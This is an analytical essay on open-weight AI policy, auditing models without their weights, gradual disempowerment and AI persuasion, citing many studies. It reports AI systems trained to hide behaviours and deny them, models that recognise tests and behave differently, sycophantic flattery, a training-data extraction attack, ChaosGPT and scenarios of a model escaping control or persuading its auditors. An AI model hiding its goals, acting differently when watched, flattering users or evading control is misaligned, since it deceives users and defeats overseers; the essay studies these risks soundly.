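Alexander's strongest objection to his own argument is that biological attacks are rare and AI is advancing quickly, so there may be no small attack before a large one becomes possible. How likely that is depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose terrorists attempt one biological attack a year on average, at random times. If AI doubled their effectiveness every four months, they would go from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective in about three years, and the chance of no attempt in that time would be about 5%. If AI doubled it every month, this would take nine months, and the chance would be about 47%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking should alarm people in any case.

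The ban he expects would stop new releases but could not undo earlier ones, so criminals would keep the models they had already downloaded. Suppose the first small attack uses a two-year-old model. By the time governments react, people may have copies of a much more dangerous one. Waiting therefore seems reasonable for hacking, where the early harms are frequent and people can repair much of the damage, but it is riskier for biology.

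### Out of sight

Restricting access could also make dangerous uses harder to see. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that if governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, people will turn to smuggled hardware, unapproved services and providers in countries with weaker rules. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools.

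This shows that people get around rules, but it doesn't show much about restricted weights. An employee who secretly uses ChatGPT at work is hidden from her employer, but OpenAI can still see her requests. A person running a downloaded model on her own machine may be invisible to everyone, even if the download was legal. Gomes would need to show that restriction hides more dangerous activity than publication does. His argument is more convincing for poorer countries, where the only good alternative to open weights may be a foreign company's service.

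Gomes would let weights spread widely and put the controls in the chips instead. Powerful hardware would keep signed records of large training runs and regularly report that it was following the rules. If it missed a report, its abilities would be reduced. Older chips would remain outside these controls for years. The plan also takes away much of what people want from open weights, since Alexander's yeoman would own his model but run it on a machine that other people could slow down. Gomes wants several countries to share control of the rules, with protections for civil liberties, which would make abuse harder but wouldn't restore the owner's independence.

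### Release conditions by capability

Governments and companies can treat open-weight models differently depending on their risk. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or gives access only to vetted users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Developers should judge a model by the worst a well-funded attacker could get it to do after altering it, so the danger threshold should be lower than for a hosted model.

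The zones also depend on how well society can cope. A model that could disable hospitals this year might be safe to publish in three years, once hospitals have repaired the faults it can find. The scheme is therefore more flexible than a permanent ban, and it is consistent with using the frontier lag to prepare. It does not restrict ordinary models, including any the claimant would need to write her appeal.

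The framework's weakness is that the developer usually decides which zone a model belongs in. Z.ai created the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and it presents Z.ai's release of GLM 5.3 as a good example. Z.ai let vetted security partners test the model first and published the weights later. That gave some defenders a head start, but altered copies appeared almost at once. If Anthropic's results are right, Z.ai might have kept the weights private for longer under a stricter reading of the framework. Independent testers should therefore assign the zone for the most capable models and publish their reasons, so that neither Z.ai nor a closed competitor decides.

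### What would change people's minds?

Supporters of release should become more cautious if investigators trace a series of serious break-ins to altered open-weight models, and older tools couldn't have breached the same organisations. A larger repeat of the laboratory trial could matter even more. If novices with a current open-weight model succeeded much more often than novices with only the internet, it would be hard to justify publishing that model before better biological defences existed.

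Supporters of restriction should worry less if a year passes after GLM 5.3's release without an unusual rise in successful attacks on hospitals, councils and small firms, especially if small teams can show that they used the model to fix faults they couldn't have found otherwise. They should also reconsider if developers filter dangerous biological knowledge out of a frontier-sized model and outside experts, given months and plenty of money, fail to put it back.

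Evidence on hacking will be hard to collect, because nobody can see what people do with a downloaded model. Insurers and the teams that investigate break-ins could help by recording which models the attacker and defender used, when they can tell, and whether a closed provider had refused to help the defender.

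## Can people control a system they cannot inspect?

People who want to inspect a model usually want to know what it will do. Its weights determine that, but having the weights is very different from understanding them. If nobody can yet interpret the weights reliably, the public may lose less than it seems by not having them. People without the weights can still use a system, test it, compare how it treats each of them, and demand proof that the operator followed its own rules.

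### What researchers can read in a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying the activity inside it. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder, is a separate network that breaks this activity down into "features" that people can label. For example, one feature might be active whenever a text mentions explosives. Researchers can suppress the feature to see whether the model's answer changes.

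Using related methods, Lindsey and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that when one of Anthropic's Claude models writes a rhyming couplet, it often settles on the rhyme before it starts the second line. They also reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that many model behaviours remain unexplained. A researcher who has examined 30% of a model's computations and found no mechanism for deception can't rule one out in the other 70%. Even careful explanations may be incomplete. Between 2023 and 2025, three teams explained how small networks carry out a kind of abstract arithmetic, and each new team found gaps in the earlier explanations. The amount of computation required is another obstacle.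 One of the more detailed methods can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with 9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 300 times as many. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) adds that most of the successes come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

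Inspecting a model can reveal things that questioning it does not. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model through an interface, failed.

In *AuditBench*, a larger contest with a less clear result, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open-weight Llama model to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it. An AI investigator questioned each version and made up to ten guesses about the behaviour. One of its guesses was right 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% of the time with its best tool, which used a second model to write many opening passages for the tested model to continue as plain text. None of the tools that read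 or altered the model's internal activity did as well, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

This doesn't mean the public can do as well as inspectors. The best tool bypasses the chat format, which ordinary apps don't allow. The investigator may also have used the internal tools badly, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced good evidence on their own often didn't help it. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), results on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

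Other studies suggest that the value of internal access depends on the case. *Pando* (2026) found that questioning a model worked at least as well as using internal tools when the model explained its own behaviour accurately. When it didn't, internal tools helped only if they picked out the features that mattered to the decision. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) used internal access and often found substantial bias in models that had looked nearly unbiased from outside.

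Questions alone can reveal a lot about simpler systems. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small models to predict how stroke patients would fare. They planted flaws in 24 of the 32 models, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could send each model data about invented patients and see only the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. For two models without planted flaws, Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights, but this barely improved the accuracy of its descriptions. Astra also reported many other problems. Of the reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because they were real but very small.

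A benefits agency's scoring system may be more like these models than like a chatbot. But Astra could test many invented patients, while the claimant gets only one letter. A right to send test claims might help her more than a copy of the weights would.

### Overseers who can't keep up

Better tools might not be enough for the most capable systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing technology, from the rules for sentencing software in American courts to AI companies' voluntary promises. Some sentencing software is a simple statistical model that its maker keeps secret, so requiring disclosure would solve much of the problem. Rost argues that disclosure achieves less as systems become more capable than their overseers, because the overseers can no longer judge what they see. Access to the weights gives them more to examine but doesn't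 make them better able to judge it, just as a beginner at chess can have a complete record of a grandmaster's game and still not know which move set the trap.

Rost did all the ratings alone and offers this pattern as a hypothesis. It is hard to test because the most capable systems also have some of the weakest institutions overseeing them. But Rost points out that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and it can recall them. A regulator still needs evidence of what a system does to know when to act.

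### Sealed envelopes

An operator can supply some of this evidence while keeping the system secret. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), the standard work on how to do so, argues that disclosing a system's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that the system treats people fairly.

Access to a program's code is often insufficient because even experts struggle to predict from the code what the program will do. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* recounts that the "Heartbleed" flaw entered widely used public security code in 2011 and nobody identified it until 2014. With machine learning, the code may show only how the system learned its rule, not the rule itself. Publishing a rule also doesn't prove that an agency used it. For example, people could read the program that draws a lottery's winners and still not know whether an official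 reran it until a relative won.

Kroll and colleagues use two cryptographic tools to show why disclosure is often unnecessary. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because it fixes a document's contents without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The benefits agency could use them like this:

1. Before it assesses any claims, it publishes a commitment to its model and cut-off score. If it later changes either of them, the new version won't match the commitment.
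2. When it decides the woman's claim, it publishes commitments to the data it used and to the decision.
3. It adds a proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision.
4. If she goes to court, the judge can order the agency to open the envelopes.

The woman would then know that the agency hadn't made up a rule just for her. The agency could also prove that it would have made the same decision if her work history had no gap. Kroll and colleagues suggest a similar proof that a person's credit score doesn't depend on gender. But the model could still penalise her for something that usually goes with a gap, such as low pension contributions.

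Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that proving the agency followed its rule doesn't make the rule a good one. Australia's robodebt scheme could have passed such a check because the government's system averaged people's incomes as its designers intended, but its victims needed someone to reject that rule.

Proofs are also slow to produce for large models. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. That delay would be acceptable for a benefits decision that takes weeks, but not for a chatbot.

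### Two balls and a secret choice

A well-known teaching example uses two balls to show how someone can prove a claim without revealing anything else. Ruth can't tell red from green. Her friend Karl says that two balls that look identical to her are different colours. To test him, she shows him one ball in each hand, puts both behind her back, and decides at random whether to swap them. Then she shows him the balls again and asks whether she did.

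If Karl can see the difference, he will be right every time. If he's bluffing, he has one chance in two of being right in each round. His chance of surviving 20 rounds is:

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. Ruth can now be almost certain that Karl can tell the balls apart, although she still can't see the colours and hasn't learned which ball is red. She has replaced inspection with interaction.

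The test works because Karl makes a precise claim, Ruth chooses secretly and at random, and nothing reveals her choice to him. If there's a mirror behind her, 20 right answers may show only that he saw her choices in the mirror.

It also works because a bluffer gets caught often. But a model that mishandles only one claim in 10,000 would pass 20 random tests 99.8% of the time. Testers would need to send about 30,000 claims to have a 95% chance of catching it.

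Suppose the benefits agency says that gaps in people's work histories do not affect its decisions. That statement is precise enough for a claimants' group to test by submitting pairs of invented claims that are identical except for a gap. But making false claims is usually illegal, so the group would need permission. If the agency set up a special channel for tests, it would know which claims were tests. An ombudsman could solve this by mixing the invented claims with real ones and not telling the agency which were which.

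Political questions are harder to test, because people often disagree about what a claim means. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. As Rost recounts, ProPublica found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high-risk. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true, and researchers have since proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both senses. People have to decide which kind of fairness matters more, perhaps through a public panel, because more tests wouldn't settle it.

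Secret, random tests are also rarely possible in politics. A government can't introduce and withdraw a benefits reform at random 20 times, and a company that helps plan a public test will know about it in advance.

### Five hundred users

Rare faults are easier to find when many people look for them. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 50,000 conversations. A user who has 1,000 conversations with it will meet this fault with a probability of:

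1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.02

so about 98% of such users will never see it. If 500 of them pool their reports, they will have had 500,000 conversations between them and should meet the fault about ten times. The chance that none of them meets it is only about one in 22,000.

Users also have to recognise the fault. If they notice it only one time in five, ten cases will produce two reports. If they also mistakenly report one normal conversation in 5,000, they will raise about 100 false alarms, and someone will have to find the two real reports among them. Other users can help by sending the chatbot the same words to see whether the fault returns.

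There are some faults that one person can't detect alone. The claimant can't tell from her own letter whether the agency flags people with gaps in their work histories more often than others, but 800 claimants together might be able to. If the agency had flagged 60 of 400 people with gaps and 32 of 400 without, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 500 times.

However, the people who join such a group may not be typical. Claimants whom the agency flagged have more reason to join, especially if they suspect that a gap was the cause, so the group could find a pattern that doesn't exist among claimants in general. A large group can also miss faults if its members are too similar. For example, five hundred people who use a chatbot in English won't find a fault that appears only in Bengali.

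### Faults that users found

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that had done well in the company's own tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. Users soon posted examples of extravagant flattery, including praise for terrible business ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

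The following month, users of the social network X noticed that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Grok answers in public on X, so people could easily compare its replies. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the user's question. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts. Someone who had examined only Grok's weights wouldn't have found the cause.

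Both companies acted quickly, but the faults were obvious and embarrassing. A subtler bias needs more systematic work. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping tool often seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and they posted many test images. Twitter's own analysis, published in 2021, found a preference of four percentage points for white people over Black people and eight points for women over men. The users had been right about the direction, though the most widely shared examples made the bias look larger than it was. Twitter largely stopped using the tool. It also published the model and offered prizes for finding other faults. The winner showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Access to the model helped outsiders find more problems, although users had noticed the original one without it.

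Ordinary users can also audit a system in a more organised way. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam and colleagues asked 17 people without technical training to examine a program that detects abusive comments. Each person rated a small sample of comments, and a tool used the ratings to predict where that person would disagree with the program on many more. The participants found problems that experts already knew about and others that had received little attention, such as a failure to detect veiled hatred.

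Public red-teaming, in which organisers invite people to make a model misbehave, can find faults faster because every participant is looking for them. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with models from eight developers. Judges accepted about 2,700 of these as successful attacks. One challenge was to make a model reveal a credit card number that the organisers had told it to keep secret. The results show that some faults were easy to produce, but they don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter them.

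Finding a flaw achieves little unless someone can report it safely and the company responds. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it output parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200, then gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that many people who find such flaws don't know where to report them or fear legal trouble. They propose a standard report form, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw.

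### When a model recognises a test

Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. A system might therefore pass every test the public sets and still do harm in real use.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the conditions of official emissions tests and reduced pollution mainly during those tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University discovered that something was wrong without reading the software. They measured the exhaust while driving on ordinary roads and found that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

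Pooled observation can do the same for AI, because most users aren't testing anything. If a model behaves badly only in real use, it will do so with them. This gives them an advantage even over auditors with full access. Rost doubts that weights and training logs would reliably show what such a model would do after a test. But users can report only harm they can see, so they would miss a fault that appears only next year, or one in a model that a company uses only internally. Inspectors may do better in these cases. Barez and colleagues include probes, which search a model's internal activity for particular signals, among the promising methods for finding models that recognise tests.

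### Records and inspectors

Claimants can manage without the weights more easily than without records. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, distinguishes interpretability, which means understanding how a network's numbers produce its answers, from transparency about the choices people made when they built it. A company that cannot explain how its network produces answers may still be able to disclose its system prompts, its training data and how it assessed them. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, also argues that black-box software need not make the logic of important decisions inscrutable.

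The claimant and her allies would need at least:

- the model's instructions, the sources of its training data and the criteria the company used to choose them
- a commitment to the model, instructions and cut-off score in use on each date
- the number of claims that the agency assessed, flagged and later cleared, with separate figures for people with and without gaps in their work histories
- a list of the faults that people reported and what the agency did about each one

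The numbers are especially important because a campaign mostly hears from people with complaints. In November 2019, a programmer complained that Apple's credit card gave him 20 times his wife's credit limit, and other couples reported similar differences. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The complaints were a good reason to investigate, but they couldn't show how the issuing bank treated applicants in general.

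The agency may have good reasons to keep some details secret. If it published the exact signs of fraud it looks for, fraudsters could avoid them. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about how a tax office chooses whom to audit. The agency could show those details to an inspector and publish the rest.

The inspector would also have to check that the agency is running the model it committed to. Kroll and colleagues report that in many cases American election officials used updated voting software instead of the version that testers had certified. They also warn that someone can rewrite an ordinary log to hide what a system did. The agency should therefore publish commitments to its logs as it creates them, so that the inspector can detect later changes. She could then search the logs for rare errors and read case files that are too private to publish.

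An inspector can use pooled reports to decide where to look, no matter who appoints her. A law could require an inspection once, say, 50 people had reported the same fault.

### A trial with known faults

A direct comparison would show how much people lose by not having the weights. With users' consent, researchers could plant harmless faults in a widely used assistant. Some would occur often, some once in 50,000 conversations, and some only for one group of users. One team of investigators would get the weights, a second would get reports from several thousand volunteers, and a third would get those reports and the operator's records. The researchers would compare how many faults each team found, how long it took, and how many false alarms it raised.

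If reports and records were enough to find nearly all the serious faults that the team with the weights found, the public would have much less reason to demand access to the weights. If only that team found the faults, people would need either open weights or inspectors they could trust.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so researchers should also study real failures and ask whether the company, an inspector or users noticed them first. METR, Transluce and other assessors working with AI companies could help by publishing which of their findings depended on access that outsiders lack. Researchers would also need to record how often the operator fixed a fault after people reported it, and whether anyone could have forced the operator to fix it.

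## What if AI systems themselves gain the power?

Pressure on a company works because somebody there can change the system and has a reason to listen. That may stop being true if AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions. The systems could take power suddenly, against the wishes of the people who run them. Or people could hand it over gradually, because the systems do the work better and more cheaply, and then be unable to take it back.

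### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the best-known account of the slow route. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
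3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can spend the money on lobbying for laws that let it replace more.
6. If all the systems drift the same way, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps for good.

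Most of the argument depends on the second step. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending about 70%. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because she earns money that they want. Governments also need people, including taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, which automated troops might have done.

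Kulveit and colleagues compare the likely result with states funded by oil. Such a government needs its citizens less, and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. It could pay everyone a basic income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them, which is roughly the position the woman on a disability benefit is already in.

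AI systems could gain power without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that does so may fall behind its enemies. The change could also feel pleasant for years. In one economic model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt, wages rise as automation spreads and collapse only shortly before automation is complete.

The comparison with oil states is open to doubt. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and still is. Pensioners in many rich countries do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. These examples suggest that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But Norway still depends on Norwegians to run its ministries and its army, and pensioners have working children who expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet tested whether votes are enough to protect people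 when hardly anyone's work is needed.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when a rumour starts a bank run. Fear of losing their place to AI could therefore set off conflict long before AI can take it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process, but answer that the companies that gain from it will use their money to shape law and opinion. Jedlička is right that this doesn't settle the matter. However, people resist more effectively while others still need them, so his objection is mainly a reason for hope about the next few years.

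What happens after that depends on the AI systems' goals. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues formally that the gains from trading with humans shrink to zero as an AI stops depending on them. Similarly, the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, which helps produce energy in most complex cells, after it acquired a chemical pathway that made it unnecessary. An AI that didn't need people might leave them alone, but they would still own land, energy and materials that it could use, and it might outbid them.

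### A model for everyone

A copy of a good model may keep one person in work while speeding up the replacement of everyone. Suppose 1,000 translators each translate ten pages a day. The first to use a model can translate 50, and she earns much more. Once they all use it, they can translate 50,000 pages a day. Even if lower prices double demand from 10,000 pages to 20,000, customers need only 400 translators. No translator could have prevented this by refusing to use the model, because she would have lost her customers sooner. Later, the customers may run the model themselves.

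This weakens the comparison between open weights and a yeoman's land. Land gave the yeoman an income because it was scarce. If anyone can download a model, customers won't pay much more for its work than the model costs to run. People who own chips, power stations and land will still have something scarce to sell, but most people own little of these. A translator with her own copy of a model would still have privacy and a second opinion on official systems' answers, but the copy wouldn't give her bargaining power.

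Inspection has a different weakness. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society can drift away from what people want even if every AI system follows its instructions exactly. An inspector could study the translators' model for a year and correctly report that it translates well, without detecting that drift.

Strikes lose force as employers need fewer workers, and boycotts as consumers have less to spend. Voting could keep its force longer, since a government can't openly abolish it without resistance. But politicians may come to rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws, and even interpret existing ones. People would then elect representatives who no longer made most of the decisions.

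### Many models, or one

In the sudden case, an AI system acts against its operators and tries to gain power before anyone can stop it. Supporters of wide access hope that many separately held models would check one another, so no single system could take control. Hugging Face did something like this in July, when it used a Chinese open-weight model to work out what OpenAI's models had done inside its systems.

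Checks of this kind work only if the models fail in different ways. Suppose three models review every order that an AI system sends to a power grid, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. If their mistakes are independent, one harmful order in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all learned from the same model's answers and have the same blind spots, one in ten does. How the models are trained therefore matters as well as how many there are.

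Spreading models also gives more people the chance to make a mistake. If each of ten organisations has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does in a given year is about 1%. With 1,000 organisations, it is about 63%. But a system that escaped from one of ten giant companies might control a large share of the world's computing power, while one that escaped from a small firm would have fewer machines and face more defenders. So wide access probably makes an escape more likely but each escape less serious, unless the model is good enough at hacking or persuasion to acquire more machines.

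An essay from 2025, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, criticizes popular forecasts for ignoring these escapes. Most research on AI control assumes that the operator wants to control the AI, but some people who download a model will deliberately give it autonomy. In 2023, an anonymous developer told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing, but a later model might come closer to succeeding. A model can also become more capable after its release. According to a commenter on the essay, $4,500 of further training made one tiny open model competitive with the best models of the time, but only at high-school mathematics.

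On this view, nobody has a plan for what to do if people lose control of an open-weight model. A ban would have to cover every country, because a dangerous system that escaped in one could act in all of them. Governments would have to agree on the ban within months of seeing the danger in a closed model. Then they would have to find existing copies, which might mean searching people's computers.

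Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten relies on the frontier lag, which he puts at about six months. If the closed companies have safe models, those models can use that time to warn people, prepare defences and work out a strategy before open-weight models become as dangerous. He expects defenders to keep an advantage afterwards. But he says nobody currently knows how to align AI (make it reliably pursue what people want). Without safe closed models, the head start is much less useful.

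His advice to wait for a small disaster doesn't apply to an AI takeover. He thinks people have to prepare for one in advance, because a superintelligent AI would try to hide its intentions until it was sure to win.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, made a stronger version of this reply in the discussion under the essay. In his scenario, AI systems soon improve each other so quickly that a model one year behind hardly matters. By the time the public gets such a model, vastly better systems are working for the government and the armed forces, and they would probably discover any terrorists who used it. His critic asked why a rogue AI should be terrifying in 2027 and harmless in 2028, and whether anyone had good evidence for such rapid progress. Kokotajlo said it depended on how fast AI progressed and he wasn't confident.

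His answer to the first question is right that danger depends on what defenders have. But the defence he describes is surveillance on a scale no government has ever had. It would protect people from rogue open-weight models by giving whoever commands the best systems enormous power over everyone else. If progress is slower, defenders will have a smaller advantage, and the critic's worry will be more serious.

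### Persuading the people who judge it

Collective interaction has a particular weakness here because it depends on what people believe. A mini-public can't protect anyone from an AI system that persuades the group's members to approve of it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI has become, run in Britain between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, a participant rated her agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated her agreement again. Nobody told her whether the persuader was a human or an AI. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about something non-political.

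The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned for a second round after studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's advantage over them |
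|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21p, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

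The AI seems to have won by saying more. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

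By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor humans still had a detectable effect on donations. The researchers also paid volunteers to talk to a stranger. Voters may not talk to a chatbot for 14 minutes, and a friend or a union representative might be more persuasive than a debater. Nobody yet knows whether talking to an assistant every day would renew the effect or whether people would lose interest.

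A temporary effect could still decide a vote. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. Suppose 70 members of a 100-person panel oppose letting the benefits agency automate its decisions, and each of them talks to an AI about it the evening before the vote. If 48% of them switched sides and no supporters did, the panel would approve the plan by 64 to 36. With human persuaders, the vote would be close to a tie. Members could hear the other side from a second AI, but this experiment didn't test what happens when two AIs disagree.

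The AI in these experiments argued for whatever the researchers told it to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build these systems could gain influence by deciding which positions they will argue for, even if everyone had equal access. If a system had aims of its own, it could use the same persuasive skill on its auditors. But a cheap and persuasive AI could also help a small charity compete with a rich lobby.

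### Surrendering judgement

People may also accept what an AI tells them when it isn't trying to persuade them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

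Paying people ten cents for a right answer and charging them ten cents for a wrong one helped a little. They consulted the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still said "I don't know" far less than people without AI did. The same happened when the advice appeared on the screen without being requested, as it does in many search engines.

Film trivia is very different from politics, and ten cents is a small penalty. The researchers also picked questions that would mislead people, so the results don't show that AI makes people less accurate in general, but they do show that people can lose the habit of noticing what they don't know. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students working on mathematics problems, distinguishes this from using a calculator. Someone with a calculator still does the reasoning herself, while generative AI can do both the arithmetic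 and the reasoning for her.

Evidence from real use is less alarming. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort a person's beliefs, replace her moral judgements, or lead her to act against her own values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But in most cases Sharma and colleagues could tell only that a conversation might do harm, not whether it had.

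Even a low rate can affect many people. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had one conversation a week, and one in 1,000 of those conversations had the same problem, that would be 900,000 conversations a week. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though they don't know why.

Their most troubling result for collective interaction is that users gave these conversations better ratings than average. Pooled reports can reveal a fault only if users recognise it as one. People complained about GPT-4o's flattery because it was absurd, but they might never report a model that flattered them more skilfully. A company that trains its models on users' ratings could make the problem worse without meaning to.

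### Whom does a personal assistant serve?

A personal assistant could help someone resist a persuasive AI system by checking the system's claims and arguing back. Open weights seem useful here because they let the assistant run on her own computer without sending her questions to a company. But Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, warns that an assistant on her machine can still follow permissions that its vendor wrote and can change. In May, Nvidia and Microsoft announced a laptop chip that can run a model with 120 billion parameters. Even on such a laptop, whoever controls the software around the model could decide which shops, newspapers and lawyers the assistant consults.

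Suppose the claimant asks her assistant whether to appeal, and the assistant's maker also sells software to the benefits agency. The assistant might tell her that appeals rarely succeed. She could avoid that conflict of interest by using an open-weight model and software that she or someone she trusts had checked. Even then, the model might have learned its maker's preferences in training, and she might accept its mistakes as readily as people accepted wrong answers about films.

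Lawyers offer a useful comparison. Most clients can't judge a lawyer's work, so the law forbids her to act for the other side and lets clients sue her for negligence. A similar law for assistants could require the vendor to:

- put the user's interests ahead of its own and its advertisers'
- reveal any payment that might affect the advice
- keep her questions from anyone on the other side of a dispute
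- let her take her history and settings to another provider
- pay compensation if it breaks these rules

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with other AI systems. Such delegates would help in a dispute where the other side has to follow the law. But even a perfectly loyal delegate can't bargain well for someone who has nothing the other side wants. Legal duties protect people only while courts enforce them, so people would also need to keep some influence over the government.

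### Keeping other sources of information

Stanger also wants AI that belongs to communities. She adopts an idea from Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford University. A library or historical society would run a small AI trained on local records. The AI would cite the box and folder that each answer came from, and it would shut down after a set period, such as three years, unless the community's board voted to renew it. Stanger estimates that setting this up in 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years.

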